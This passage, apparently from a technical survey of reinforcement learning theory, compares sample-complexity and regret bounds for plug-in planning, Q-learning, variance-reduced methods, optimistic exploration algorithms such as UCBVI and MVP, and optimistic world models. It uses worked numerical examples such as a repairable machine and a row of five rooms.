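For machine A, V is exactly three quarters of the effective horizon, so V² contributes a factor proportional to 1/(1−γ)² to the standard error and 1/(1−γ)⁴ to its square. The probability of a breakdown is about (1−γ)/3, which reduces the factor in the squared standard error to 1/(1−γ)³, up to a constant.

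This choice of p makes the problem almost as hard as it can be, because the machine lasts about as long as the effective horizon, and a small error in p then shifts the value a lot. If the machine had a 50% chance of breaking at each step, its value would be 1.8, and 600 draws would be enough. If it broke once in 10,000 steps, it would nearly always outlast the horizon. A learner with 300 draws would usually see no breakdown and estimate the value as 10, very close to the true 9.99.

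### Many states and many actions

Chen and colleagues add decisions by using S−1 working states, each with A buttons, and one broken state. In each working state, one button keeps the machine working with probability p₁ and all the others with probability p₀. In a baseline environment, the first button is best in every working state. Each of (S−1)(A−1) other environments differs from the baseline in a single working state, where a different button is best.

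A policy that presses a wrong button in some state loses more than 2ε whenever the agent starts there. A deterministic policy can therefore be ε-optimal only if it has the right button in every state. The learner can't concentrate its draws on a few pairs, because any pair might be the exception. With so many candidates, some inferior button is also likely to look good by chance, and this adds a logarithm. If the learner draws at most

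(1/4096) · log(SA/4)/((1−γ)³ε²)

next states per state-action pair, its policy fails to be ε-optimal with probability at least ¼ in at least one of the environments. Multiplying by the SA pairs gives a total of order SA·log(SA)/((1−γ)³ε²), which matches the plug-in method's requirement up to constants and logarithms. For episodes of H steps with transition probabilities that change from step to step, the corresponding limit is of order SAH⁴/ε², and the plug-in method reaches that too.

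The theorem requires ε < 1/(32(1−γ)), which is about 3 at γ = 0.99, so it doesn't cover the million-state example, where ε is 10. But the same argument with different constants works for ε up to about 12, because machine A is worth 75 at this γ and a machine that never breaks is worth 100.

### From logarithms to constants

Until recently, the upper and lower bounds differed by logarithmic factors. For the plug-in method, proofs that covered every ε had a logarithmic factor that grew with 1/(1−γ) or 1/ε. Zurek and Chen removed this dependence in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (November 2026).

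Their theorem is about a learner who draws n next states for every pair and plans in the resulting model. With probability at least 1−δ, every policy whose value in the model is within 1/((1−γ)n) of the model's best is also within

η = 37 · √( log(16SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³n) )

of the true optimum from every state. The model's optimal Q-function is within η of Q∗ as well. So for any ε up to 1/(1−γ), it is enough to draw 37² · log(16SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) next states per pair, rounded up.

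Zurek and Chen keep the leave-one-out model, in which a state s is absorbing and worth a chosen number u. But they replace the grid of values for u, whose size had ended up inside the logarithm, with only two values. For an action a in state s, they consider the Bellman residual

φ(u) = (u − r(s,a))/γ − (true average of the next-state values when s is worth u).

Raising u by 1 raises the first term by 1/γ, which is more than 1, and the average by at most 1, so φ increases with u. If a is the action the planner chooses and û is the value of s in the estimated model, φ(û) is the one-step error that the proof has to bound. Because φ is increasing, if two numbers enclose û, the values of φ at those numbers enclose φ(û). It is therefore enough to find two numbers that enclose û with high probability and are chosen without looking at the draws from (s,a). If the planner doesn't choose a, deleting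 that action leaves the model's optimal values unchanged, so they don't depend on the draws from (s,a).

Their matching lower bound is for S ≥ 2, A ≥ 3, γ ≥ ½, ε ≤ 1/(2(1−γ)) and δ ≤ ¼. There is a family of (S−1)(A−1) MDPs such that any method that comes within ε/27 of the optimum with probability at least 1−δ on all of them needs at least

(SA/96) · log(SA/(8δ)) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

transitions. The bound holds even for methods that return randomized policies. With both results stated for the same loss, the sample complexity is SA·log(SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) up to a constant factor.

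That constant factor is about 96 million, the product of 37², 27² and 96. Much of it probably comes from the proofs, since the gap for the two machines was only a factor of about two. Still, for the million-state problem with ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 300 million draws per pair, but the transition table has only a million entries per pair. With these constants, the theorem would require fewer samples than the table has entries only above roughly 400 million states.

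The lower bound also applies only to nonadaptive sampling, in which the learner fixes the number of draws for each pair before seeing any data. An adaptive learner could stop sampling an action once it looked clearly bad. For adaptive learners, Zurek and Chen cite a lower bound with log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ). In the million-state problem with δ = 0.05, these logarithms are 3 and 19, so the known bounds leave open the possibility that adaptive sampling reduces the number of samples by a factor of about six. The 2013 paper by Azar and colleagues claimed that the larger logarithm applies to adaptive methods too, but Zurek and Chen report gaps in its proof. The lower bound's dependence on the third power of the effective horizon doesn't rely on that proof.

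### Average reward instead of discounted reward

The sharper logarithm matters more when the aim is the highest long-run average reward per step, with no discount. One way to solve such a problem is to plan with a discount factor γ close to 1. This factor should move closer to 1 as the learner gets more data, so any logarithm of 1/(1−γ) in a bound keeps growing.

Without a discount, the effective horizon is infinite, so another quantity must replace it. Zurek and Chen use two, the span and the diameter. The span is the largest difference in total reward between two starting states under the best policy. For the repairable machine from the first section, it is 2.4, the reward lost during an average repair. The diameter is the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart, using the quickest policy for each trip. For the machine, the quickest policy takes an average of four steps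 from broken to working and two from working to broken, so the diameter is 4.

The span is never larger than the diameter and can be far smaller. If a machine had a harmless state that no policy could reach in under a million steps on average, the diameter would be at least a million, while the span could stay at 2.4.

The span theorem applies when the MDP is weakly communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The learner needs a number H that is at least the span, and sets the discount factor γ̄ so that

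1/(1−γ̄) = √( nH / log(8SA/δ) ).

For the repairable machine with H = 2.4 and δ = 0.05, this is an effective horizon of 61 steps with 10,000 draws per pair, and ten times as many with a million. With probability at least 1−δ, every policy within 1/((1−γ̄)n) of the best in the discounted model then has a long-run average reward within

802 · √( H·log(8SA/δ) / n )

of the optimum.

In the diameter theorem, the learner plans for average reward directly, with no discount and no advance knowledge of the diameter. If every state can be reached from every other and the diameter is at most D, then with probability at least 1−δ the loss in average reward is at most

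54 · √( D·log(24S³A/δ) / n ).

This holds for every deterministic policy that is bias-optimal in the model, meaning that it has the highest long-run average reward and, among policies with that average, earns the most reward on the way to it.

A lower bound shows that neither rate can improve by more than a constant factor under nonadaptive sampling. It requires even S and A with S ≥ 2 and A ≥ 4, ε ≤ ¼, δ ≤ ¼, and a whole number D of at least log(S/2)/log(A/2), because A actions can't connect S states by arbitrarily short routes. For a family of SA/4 MDPs with diameters of at most 5D, any method that comes within ε/32 of the best average with probability at least 1−δ on all of them needs at least

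(SA/8) · (D/ε²) · log(SA/(8δ))

transitions.

The span theorem has the better rate but a much larger constant. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 per step on the repairable machine with δ = 0.05 takes about a billion draws per pair under the span theorem, compared with about ten million under the diameter theorem. Zurek and Chen did not try to optimize the span theorem's constants.

### Evaluating a policy without a model

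The lower limits hold for every method, so they can also be used to judge methods that never build a model. One such method, temporal-difference (TD) learning, estimates the value of a fixed policy. It stores one number V(s) per state, and after each transition it moves V(s) a fraction α of the way towards r + γV(s′). Storing these values for a million states takes 4 megabytes, while a full transition table for one policy has 10¹² entries and takes 4 terabytes.

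With a sampling oracle, TD learning can draw one next state for every state in each round and update all its values at once. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that it needs about S/((1−γ)³ε²) transitions for any ε up to 1, ignoring logarithms. This is the fewest any method can need when each state has one action. Earlier guarantees for plain TD learning grew with the fifth power of the effective horizon. Chen and colleagues have since extended the result to every ε up to 1/(1−γ). Their proof again bounds the variance along a whole path.

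For policy evaluation, then, a learner can save nearly all the memory without needing more samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Its last estimate is accurate enough without averaging in earlier ones, but this requires a careful choice of the step size α. With the textbook choice α = 1/t in round t, an error in the starting values can shrink as slowly as t^{−(1−γ)}. At that rate, halving the error when γ = 0.99 would take 2¹⁰⁰ rounds. A suitable small constant avoids this, as does a step size that falls roughly like 1/(1+(1−γ)t).

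### Why Q-learning needs more

Q-learning differs from TD learning in one operation: each update takes a maximum over the next state's Q-values, which are noisy estimates.

For example, suppose the unrepairable machine A has two buttons that do exactly the same thing. Its value is still 7.5, but Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for each button and updates them with independent draws. With α = 0.01, the two estimates typically differ by about 0.1, so the larger one is about 0.05 above their average. Each update uses the larger estimate, and the machine is usually still working at the next step, so the excess is carried into both estimates and accumulates until the machine's estimated value is about 0.4 too high. With a single button, there would be no maximum to take, and the errors would cancel on average.

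A smaller step size reduces the noise and therefore the overestimation. Bringing the excess down from 0.4 to 0.1 requires an α about 15 times smaller, and the influence of the starting values then takes about 15 times as many rounds to fade. In general, for that influence to fade within T rounds, α must be at least about 1/((1−γ)T). For machines like this one, the excess is of order √α/(1−γ)^{3/2}. Substituting the smallest such α gives an error of about 1/((1−γ)²√T), so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) rounds.

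Li and colleagues proved that this fourth power is correct for Q-learning. Their upper bound is SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) transitions, up to logarithms, where previous analyses of the plain algorithm had a fifth power. For the lower bound, they constructed an MDP with four states and two actions. If γ is at least ¾, all estimates start at zero, and T is at least a constant times 1/(1−γ)², then in some state the mean squared error of the estimated value after T rounds is at least

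c / ((1−γ)⁴ · T · log²T)

for some constant c. This holds for any constant step size and for any step size of the form 1/(1+c′(1−γ)t).

At γ = 0.99, the additional factor of 1/(1−γ) is 100. For the million-state problem with ε = 10, it raises the total from 10¹¹ transitions to 10¹³. At a thousand transitions a second, a simulator would take about 300 years to generate the samples instead of about three.

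However, the lower bound applies to estimated values, and a learner with inaccurate values can still have a good policy. With two identical buttons, Q-learning overestimates the machine's value by 0.4 but can't choose wrongly, because both buttons are equally good. The upper bound also applies to values. Using Singh and Yee's worst-case inequality to convert it into a guarantee for the resulting policy raises the exponent on the effective horizon from four to six.

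### Reducing the noise

Variance-reduced Q-learning reduces the noise in its updates by working in stages. At the start of each stage, the learner freezes its current values as a reference V̄ and uses a large batch of draws to estimate the average of V̄ over the next states of every state-action pair. In later updates, it only has to estimate the average difference between its current values V and V̄, then add that to the stored result. At γ = 0.99, next-state values can have a standard deviation of 50. If V̄ is within 1 of V everywhere, the difference has a standard deviation of at most 1, so the learner can estimate its average just as accurately with 2,500 times fewer draws.

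Martin Wainwright proved in 2019 that this method reaches SA/((1−γ)³ε²), up to logarithms, for every ε up to 1. The learner must store batch averages and reference values as well as its Q-values, which roughly doubles the memory. An earlier variant called speedy Q-learning also doubled the storage, but its bound grows with the fourth power of 1/(1−γ), so its guarantee is no better than the one Li and colleagues later proved for the plain algorithm.

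The guarantee for variance-reduced Q-learning doesn't improve for ε above 1, so a learner who would accept a larger error still has to draw as many samples as for ε = 1. The table compares how many draws per state-action pair are enough to estimate Q∗ to within ε at γ = 0.99, omitting constants and logarithms. The memory figures are for the million-state problem and assume the plug-in method stores its draws as a list.

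| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 50 | Memory at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 400 | 400 gigabytes |
| Q-learning | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 40,000 | 40 megabytes |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | about 80 megabytes |

Variance reduction has the better guarantee only when ε is below 1/√(1−γ), which is 10 here. Above that, plain Q-learning needs fewer draws, though still 100 times as many as the plug-in method.

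A newer method has the same restriction. *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (Jia and Lan, 2026) combines variance reduction with a version of value iteration that changes the policy gradually, and gives the sample complexity as SA/((1−γ)³ε²) up to logarithmic factors. But the batch size in its theorem is proportional to 1/((1−γ)³ · min(u,1)²), where u is the error at the start of the current stage. An error above 1 therefore counts as 1, and the method matches the limit only for ε up to 1. The method also isn't clearly model-free, because each stage after the first solves a system of equations with an estimated transition table.

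The method also produces a policy that stays close to an optimal one and, with a suitable measure of distance, gives the optimal actions positive probability. This makes the policy a better starting point for an agent that will keep learning. Jia and Lan also prove a rate of SA/((1−γ)⁵ε) for problems with a strongly convex regularizer, such as a penalty on policies that are nearly deterministic. For very small ε this is below SA/((1−γ)³ε²), but it doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the regularizer changes the objective.

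### Memory and computation against samples

The plug-in method needs fewer transitions than Q-learning but can take more computation, so the better choice depends on how hard transitions are to obtain. For the million-state problem with ε = 10, the plug-in method draws 10¹¹ transitions, and value iteration then reads all of them in each of about 1,450 sweeps. That takes roughly 1.5 · 10¹⁴ elementary operations, or 40 hours at a billion per second. Q-learning draws 10¹³ transitions but uses each one once and then discards it. If it needs one operation per transition, its updates take less than three hours at the same speed.

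If the simulator produces a thousand transitions a second, computation time hardly matters and the plug-in method is about 100 times faster than Q-learning. At a billion a second, the plug-in method still takes 40 hours, while Q-learning finishes in about six. The two take equally long at about 70 million transitions a second. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so the true crossover could be far from there. But they show why a method with a worse sample complexity can be the sensible choice when simulation is fast but a poor one when every transition is a real trial.

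A learner could also store its transitions and run Q-learning over them many times. With suitably decreasing step sizes, its estimates would converge to the optimal Q-function of the estimated model, which is what the plug-in method computes. Q-learning would then need no more samples than the plug-in method, but it would need the same 400 gigabytes. So the extra samples Q-learning otherwise needs come from discarding each transition after one use, not from the update rule alone.

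It is still unknown whether a method with little memory can find a good policy with the fewest possible samples at every accuracy. Chen and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that no model-free algorithm is known to be minimax optimal when ε is much larger than 1. They take this as a sign that such methods are inherently worse when data are scarcest. No one has proved this yet. The lower bound of Li and colleagues applies to one algorithm with particular step sizes, and the general lower bound applies to methods with any amount of memory. A proof would have to show that every method with little memory needs more samples, as theorists have shown for model-free methods in some large classes of models. It would also have to depend on the need to choose between actions, because TD learning uses little memory and can evaluate a fixed policy at every accuracy with the fewest possible samples, up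 to logarithmic factors.

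## Learning a model while acting in the environment

Without a sampling oracle, an agent uses the model it is still learning to choose which states to visit, so an early mistake in the model can keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct the mistake.

### Why the plug-in method can get stuck

An agent moves through a row of five rooms in episodes of 20 steps, starting each episode in room 1. In rooms 1 to 4 it can rest, which gives a reward of 0.1 and leaves it where it is, or advance, which gives no reward. Advancing takes it to the next room with probability 0.9 and otherwise drops it into a pit, where it gets no reward for the rest of the episode. Once it reaches room 5, it stays there and gets a reward of 1 per step. An agent that always advances reaches room 5 with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, and then gets a reward of 16 over the remaining steps, so its expected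 total reward is 10.5. Resting for the whole episode gives a total reward of 2.

Suppose the agent knows everything except where advancing leads. It replans with the plug-in method after every episode, and it assumes that an untried action leads to each of the six states (the rooms and the pit) with equal probability. A one-in-six chance of reaching room 5 is worth about 3, so the agent advances in the first episode. If it falls into the pit from room 3, its only sample from that room is a fall, and it estimates the probability of getting through as zero. Resting now looks best, so the agent rests in every later episode and never collects the data that would correct its estimate. The agent has a 34 per cent chance of falling in the first episode, and if it does, it loses 8.5 in every later episode.

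Control theorists call this the closed-loop identification problem. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work from the 1970s. In 1979, Borkar and Varaiya showed that an agent's estimates can settle on a model that correctly predicts what happens under the agent's own policy but is wrong about other actions. In the five-room example, the model is exactly right about resting, so nothing the agent sees contradicts it.

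### Optimism in place of a known model

One remedy is to count how often the agent has tried each action. In 1998, Kearns and Singh presented E3, short for "explicit explore or exploit", which plans either to earn reward within the states it has sampled well or to reach the others. Brafman and Tennenholtz simplified the idea in R-max. Until the agent has tried an action in a state m times, R-max's planner assumes that the action leads to the highest possible reward forever. The agent then either earns nearly the best possible reward or soon reaches a state-action pair it has not tried enough. With m = 50, a single fall from room 3 would not stop the agent from trying again.

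R-max has a weak guarantee, however. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (Ji and Li, 2023) lists its bound on the number of steps at which the agent's policy is not ε-optimal as S²A/((1−γ)⁶ε³), up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound for any algorithm is SA/((1−γ)³ε²). With S = 100 states, A = 10 actions, an effective horizon 1/(1−γ) of 20 and ε = 1, the formulas give about 6 trillion steps for R-max and 8 million for the lower bound.

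Azar, Osband and Munos replaced the fixed threshold with a gradual bonus in 2017. Their algorithm, upper confidence bound value iteration or UCBVI, works as follows when the rewards are known:

1. Set every value estimate Q_h(s,a) to H, the most an episode can pay.
2. Run one episode, always taking the action with the highest Q-value.
3. For each state s, action a and step h, update the count N_h(s,a) of visits and set P̂_h(s′|s,a) to the fraction of them that led to s′.
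4. Working backwards from the last step, compute Q_h(s,a) = min{ r_h(s,a) + Σ P̂_h(s′|s,a) V_{h+1}(s′) + b_h(s,a), H } and V_h(s) = max Q_h(s,a), with the sum over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a.
5. Return to step 2.

Without the bonus b_h(s,a), this would be the plug-in method. The bonus must be at least as large as the likely error in the average next-state value. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bonus of about H/√N, up to logarithms, where N is the number of visits. Bernstein's inequality usually gives a smaller bonus, √(v/N) + H/N, where v is the variance of the next-state values in the model.

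After one fall from room 1, the simpler bonus for advancing there is 20/√1 = 20, so the agent tries again. If advancing from room 1 always led to the pit, the agent would give up after about 100 attempts, when the bonus had shrunk to 20/√100 = 2, the value of resting. Optimism can therefore make the agent repeat a bad action, but only a limited number of times.

### Regret as a sum of bonuses

Let V^k be the optimistic value function in episode k and π_k the policy the agent follows. With high probability, the bonuses are large enough that V^k is never below the true optimum V∗. The regret in that episode is therefore at most V^k − V^{π_k} at the starting state. This step removes V∗, which nobody knows, and leaves two values for the same policy. Subtracting their Bellman equations gives, for the state and action at step h,

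V^k_h − V^{π_k}_h ≤ b_h + (P̂_h − P_h)V^k_{h+1} + P_h(V^k_{h+1} − V^{π_k}_{h+1}).

The last term is the same difference one step later, so we can repeat the substitution until the episode ends. The regret is then at most the sum of the bonuses along the agent's path, plus the model errors (P̂_h − P_h)V^k_{h+1} and random fluctuations that largely cancel. Apart from those errors and fluctuations, an episode can add much regret only if the agent visits state-action pairs with large bonuses, and each visit shrinks the bonus there.

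To add up the bonuses over K episodes, take the main part of the Bernstein version, √(v/N). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total is at most

√(sum of all 1/N) · √(sum of all v).

In the first sum, successive visits to one combination of state, action and step contribute 1 + 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows only like log K. There are SAH combinations, so this sum is about SAH, up to logarithms. The second sum is about KH², because the total variance along a path is at most H², as in the oracle setting. The product of their square roots is √(SAH³K). The simpler bonus replaces v with H² at every step, which gives √(SAH⁴K).

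Including the model errors, UCBVI's regret is at most

√(SAH³K) + H³S²A,

up to logarithms. Chen and colleagues state this version, for transition probabilities that can change from step to step. The original proof covered probabilities that stay the same.

Dividing the leading term by K gives the average loss per episode, which falls to ε after SAH³/ε² episodes, or SAH⁴/ε² transitions. The plug-in method with an oracle needs the same number of transitions. So in the worst case, once K is large enough, having to explore increases the number of transitions needed by at most logarithmic factors. The guarantee without an oracle is weaker in one way, because it covers the average starting state instead of every state.

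But K has to be very large. For S = 100, A = 10 and H = 20, the leading term is about 2,800√K and the other term is 800 million. Regret cannot exceed HK = 20K, the total reward available, so the bound is informative only when it is below 20K. The leading term alone falls below 20K after 20,000 episodes, but the full bound does so only after about 41 million. The leading term becomes the larger of the two only after 80 billion episodes, when the bound on the average loss per episode is already down to 0.02. The theorem therefore proves UCBVI optimal only at accuracies that few users would need.

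### Where the burn-in comes from

The term H³S²A comes from the model errors (P̂_h − P_h)V^k_{h+1}. The estimate P̂_h and the values V^k_{h+1} both depend on the agent's past data, so the standard inequalities for averages of independent draws don't apply. The proof for UCBVI replaces V^k with V∗, which is fixed, and bounds the remainder (P̂_h − P_h)(V^k_{h+1} − V∗_{h+1}) separately. Since V^k − V∗ still depends on the data, the bound has to cover many possible vectors, which adds a factor of S. The remainder becomes negligible as V^k approaches V∗, but this can take a long time.

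Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a way around this in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. As in the oracle setting, P̂_h and V^k_{h+1} use transitions from different steps. They would be independent if the visit counts were fixed in advance, but the counts depend on what the agent has seen. A proof can still cover every possible history of visit counts, and its error bound then includes the logarithm of the number of histories.

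That penalty is too large for UCBVI, which replans after every episode, so the proof would have to distinguish (SA)^{KH} histories. For a billion episodes in the example, the logarithm of this number is about 140 billion.

Zhang and colleagues therefore analysed a modified version of an algorithm called Monotonic Value Propagation, or MVP. It updates the estimate for a combination of state, action and step only when the number of visits reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each update uses only the transitions since the previous one, so after the eighth visit the estimate is based on visits 5 to 8. Discarding the older data costs only a constant factor. The number of relevant histories falls to at most

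(4SAHK)^{SAH·log₂K + 1},

and its logarithm, in the example, to about 19 million. More importantly, this logarithm is SAH multiplied by logarithmic factors. The leading term of the regret already contains SAH, so the proof no longer needs the additional factor of S.

MVP uses the variance-based bonus √(v/N) + H/N, with constants that ensure that a higher value for a next state never lowers the estimate for the state before it. Optimism at later steps therefore carries over to earlier ones, and the algorithm's name refers to this property. The variance v is measured with the optimistic values, so overestimates can also inflate it. But if x is the total overestimation, the sum of the variances is at most about KH² + Hx. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives

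x ≤ √(SAH·(KH² + Hx)) + SAH²,

and so x is at most about √(SAH³K) + SAH². In the example SAH² is 400,000, compared with 800 million for UCBVI's second term. It is also never larger than √(SAH³K) once K reaches SAH = 20,000, which is where the leading term drops below the trivial bound. Before that, the trivial bound applies anyway.

### MVP's regret and the lower bound

The regret of MVP, up to logarithms, is at most

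min{ √(SAH³K), HK }

for every number of episodes from one upwards. No algorithm can do better than a constant times this expression in the worst case. Chen and colleagues prove the lower bound with S/2 separate copies of a machine that pays 1 per step until it breaks. Each episode starts at one of the copies, chosen at random. Most actions break the machine with probability 1/H, but at each step one action breaks it with probability 1/H − ε₀/H². Always choosing wrongly costs about ε₀ per episode, up to a constant. Telling the actions apart takes about H³/ε₀² trials of each, and K episodes provide only about 2K/(SA). If ε₀ is about √(SAH³/K), the agent can't reliably find the better actions in time, so it loses about ε₀K = √(SAH³K).

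With a million episodes in the example, ε₀ is 2.8. An ordinary action then breaks the machine 5 per cent of the time, and the best action breaks it 4.3 per cent of the time. After about 2,000 trials per action, each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so the learner can't reliably pick the best of ten actions.

The upper bound of Zhang and colleagues, though, has a large logarithmic factor, log⁵(SAHK/δ), under the square root. Even if the unspecified constant is 1, with δ = 0.05 the bound is smaller than the trivial one in the example only after more than two trillion episodes. The theorem shows how regret grows with S, A, H and K, but a practitioner can't use it to decide how many episodes to plan for. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) studies these logarithmic factors.

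MVP also does better on easier problems without any adjustment. Zhang and colleagues prove that its expected regret is at most √(SAH²Kv∗), up to logarithms, where v∗ is the value of the best policy. If the best policy earns only 1 per episode in the example, this is about 4.5 times smaller than the general bound. Another bound replaces the worst-case variance with the problem's actual variance. When outcomes are deterministic, this bound reduces to SAH², so total regret in the example is at most about 400,000, up to logarithms, however long the agent continues.

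Because MVP rarely updates its estimates, it rarely changes its policy. Over a billion episodes in the example, it replans at most 600,000 times, while UCBVI replans a billion times. This matters in applications where every new policy needs approval or installation.

Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has proved a lower bound showing that UCBVI needs its burn-in, so the 80 billion episodes may be an artifact of the proof.

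An agent can use the same exploration to learn policies for several reward functions. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of SAH³·log M/ε² for learning near-optimal policies for M reward functions, again without a burn-in. For a hundred reward functions, log M is 4.6, so learning all the policies together takes far fewer episodes than learning each one separately. An earlier bound by Ridel and Cohen had an additional term of S²AH⁴/ε. In the example, with ε = 1, that term is 16 billion episodes, while SAH³/ε² is 8 million.

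All these results without a burn-in are for episodes in which the transition probabilities can change from step to step. When the probabilities are fixed, the agent has fewer numbers to estimate, but the same table applies at every step, so the draws behind P̂ also affect the values at later steps and the independence argument no longer works. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) gives a regret of √(SAK) + S⁸A³, up to logarithms, for problems with fixed probabilities when the total reward in an episode is at most 1. The leading term doesn't depend on H, but for 100 states and 10 actions the second term is 10¹⁹. Whether the second term can be removed is an open question.

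### Exploring without a transition table

Optimism also works without a model. In 2018, Chi Jin and colleagues added a bonus to Q-learning. At the nth visit to a state-action pair at step h, their algorithm moves Q_h(s,a) a fraction

(H+1)/(H+n)

of the way towards r + V_{h+1}(s′) + b_n, where b_n is about √(H³/n), up to logarithms.

The proof depends on the step size (H+1)/(H+n). With this choice, the combined weight of an early error in all later estimates is 1 + 1/H, and compounding it over H steps gives at most e, about 2.7. With 1/n, the estimate would be a plain average over all visits, including early ones when V_{h+1} was still far too high. The combined weight would then grow like log K and could compound over H steps. The drawback of (H+1)/(H+n) is that the algorithm uses mainly recent data. For H = 20, the last 5 per cent of visits carry about two thirds of the weight, so the estimates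 are noisier and the bonus has to be larger.

The resulting regret is √(SAH⁵K), up to logarithms, which is H times MVP's. The algorithm therefore needs H² times as many episodes to reach the same average loss, or 400 times as many in the example. It stores only SAH = 20,000 values, while the full transition table has two million entries. Both fit easily in a modern computer's memory, so saving memory is a good reason to choose the model-free method only when there are many more states.

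The guarantee for optimistic Q-learning has no burn-in, however. In the example, its proven bound is lower than UCBVI's until about 220 million episodes. Model-based learning has the better guarantee for every number of episodes K only because of MVP.

More elaborate versions of Q-learning reach √(SAH³K) by reducing the variance of their updates, but only after a burn-in. The table, based on the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, shows how many episodes each algorithm needs before its guarantee is optimal. It omits constants and logarithms.

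| Algorithm | Burn-in | For S = 100, A = 10, H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (model-based) | S³AH³ | 8 · 10¹⁰ |
| MVP, 2021 analysis (model-based) | S³AH | 2 · 10⁸ |
| MVP, 2023 version (model-based) | none | none |
| UCB-Advantage (model-free) | S⁶A⁴H²⁷ | 10⁵¹ |
| Q-learning with momentum | SAH⁵ | 3 · 10⁹ |
| Q-learning with early-settled reference values (model-free) | SAH⁹ | 5 · 10¹⁴ |

Q-learning with momentum has the shortest burn-in of the last three, but Ji and Li note that it uses a lot of memory because it has to store all its momentum corrections. The early-settled version stores only about SAH numbers. Its burn-in grows in proportion to S, so it compares well with UCBVI when there are many states and few steps.

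The same trade-off appears in discounted problems, where the agent acts indefinitely without restarts. Ji and Li's algorithm was the first model-free method with optimal regret in this setting, which is √(SAT/(1−γ)³) after T steps, up to logarithmic factors. Its burn-in is SA/(1−γ)¹³ steps, compared with S³A²/(1−γ)⁴ for a discounted version of UCBVI. With 100 states, 10 actions and an effective horizon of 20, the burn-in is 8 · 10¹⁹ steps for the model-free method and 1.6 · 10¹³ for UCBVI. With the same horizon and number of actions, the model-free method has the shorter burn-in only above about 226,000 states. Ji and Li have in mind problems with many states and short horizons, such as noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, which has 3²⁵ configurations, or about 850 billion, but lasts at most 25 moves.

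### Optimism in neural networks

When the states are camera images or game screens, an agent almost never sees the same state twice, so counting visits is no longer useful. Agents such as DreamerV3 train one neural network, called a world model, to predict what happens next, and another to choose actions using rollouts from the first. Mete and colleagues point out that this has the same structure as the plug-in method, and so the same risk of getting stuck. To address this, they make the model itself optimistic.

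They build on a method that Kumar and Becker published in 1982, which chooses the model that maximizes

α(t) · (value of the best policy in the model) + (average log-likelihood of the t observed transitions).

In the five rooms, suppose the agent has fallen once from room 3 and has seen 100 transitions in all. With α(t) = 1/√t = 0.1, this rule sets the probability of getting through from room 3 to about 99 per cent, because contradicting one observation in a hundred lowers the likelihood only slightly and room 5 has a high value. The agent therefore tries again. After many attempts, the observations from room 3 would outweigh the reward term. The estimates converge to the truth only if α(t) shrinks to zero slowly enough that t·α(t) still grows without limit.

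To apply this to neural networks, Mete and colleagues add a term to the world model's training loss:

−α · Σ A_ℓ · log p(s_{ℓ+1}|s_ℓ,a_ℓ) − η · Σ (entropy of the prediction at step ℓ).

The sums run over the steps of a rollout. A_ℓ is the advantage, which measures how much the return from step ℓ exceeded the prediction of the agent's value network. Training therefore makes the model more likely to predict transitions that lead to unexpectedly high rewards. The entropy term keeps the predictions from becoming too certain. Training this way needs no estimate of uncertainty, but it raised training time on one game from 115 to 138 minutes.

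The main test was Atari100K, a set of 26 video games with about two hours of play each. A score of 0 per cent matches random play, and 100 per cent matches a human player. Over ten runs, the optimistic version of DreamerV3 averaged 152.68 per cent, compared with 97.45 for the original. But two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 97 per cent of that gain. In Krull the average doubled while the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few unusually high scores produced the increase. The improvement in Up N Down is more convincing, since the median more than tripled. The optimistic version had the higher average in 14 of the 26 games and the lower in 11.

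The method is meant for games with rare rewards, where its results were mixed. In Private Eye the average score rose from 894 to 1,676, but the median stayed at 100, and a human scores about 70,000. In Freeway both versions scored zero. An optimistic version of another agent, STORM, scored 6.38 in Freeway, where the original scored zero, and the average over all games rose from 75.90 to 80.68 per cent. Mete and colleagues also report gains on two simulated control tasks with rare rewards and similar performance on most of the other control tasks.

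Several steps in the proof for UCBVI and MVP have no counterpart in this method:

- **Optimistic values.** The bonuses guarantee that V^k is at least V∗. Nothing guarantees this for the neural network, so the regret is no longer bounded by V^k − V^{π_k}. The added loss can only favour outcomes that the agent's reward and value networks already rate highly, while UCBVI gives the maximum value to any action the agent has never tried.
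- **Shrinking bonuses.** The sum of 1/N stays small because there are only SAH combinations to visit. With images there is no such limit, and the method has no bonus that falls with each visit.
- **Exact planning.** UCBVI computes the best policy for its optimistic values at every update. A neural network that learns from rollouts may not find it.

Kumar and Becker's theory doesn't cover the experiments either. Mete and colleagues kept α fixed at 0.0001, so the bias in the model never disappears, and they left a convergence analysis of the gradient-based method to future work. The size of α also affects performance, which was poor at 0.1 in a control task where the agent has to swing up a pole.

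## Learning from a fixed set of past data

An agent that can act in its environment eventually corrects an overestimate, because it tries the overvalued action and sees what happens. A learner with a fixed dataset can't do this. It plans once, and any error left in its model carries over into the policy.

### One lucky trial

Suppose the log for the repairable machine contains 1,000 slow runs and one fast run, and the operator already knows how repairs work. There is a 50 per cent chance that the machine kept working after the fast run. If it did, the plug-in method estimates that running fast never breaks it, which makes running fast worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, compared with 3 for running slowly. The operator therefore runs the machine fast, which is actually worth 2.5. Adding another 10,000 slow runs to the log would not correct the error, because it comes from the single fast run.

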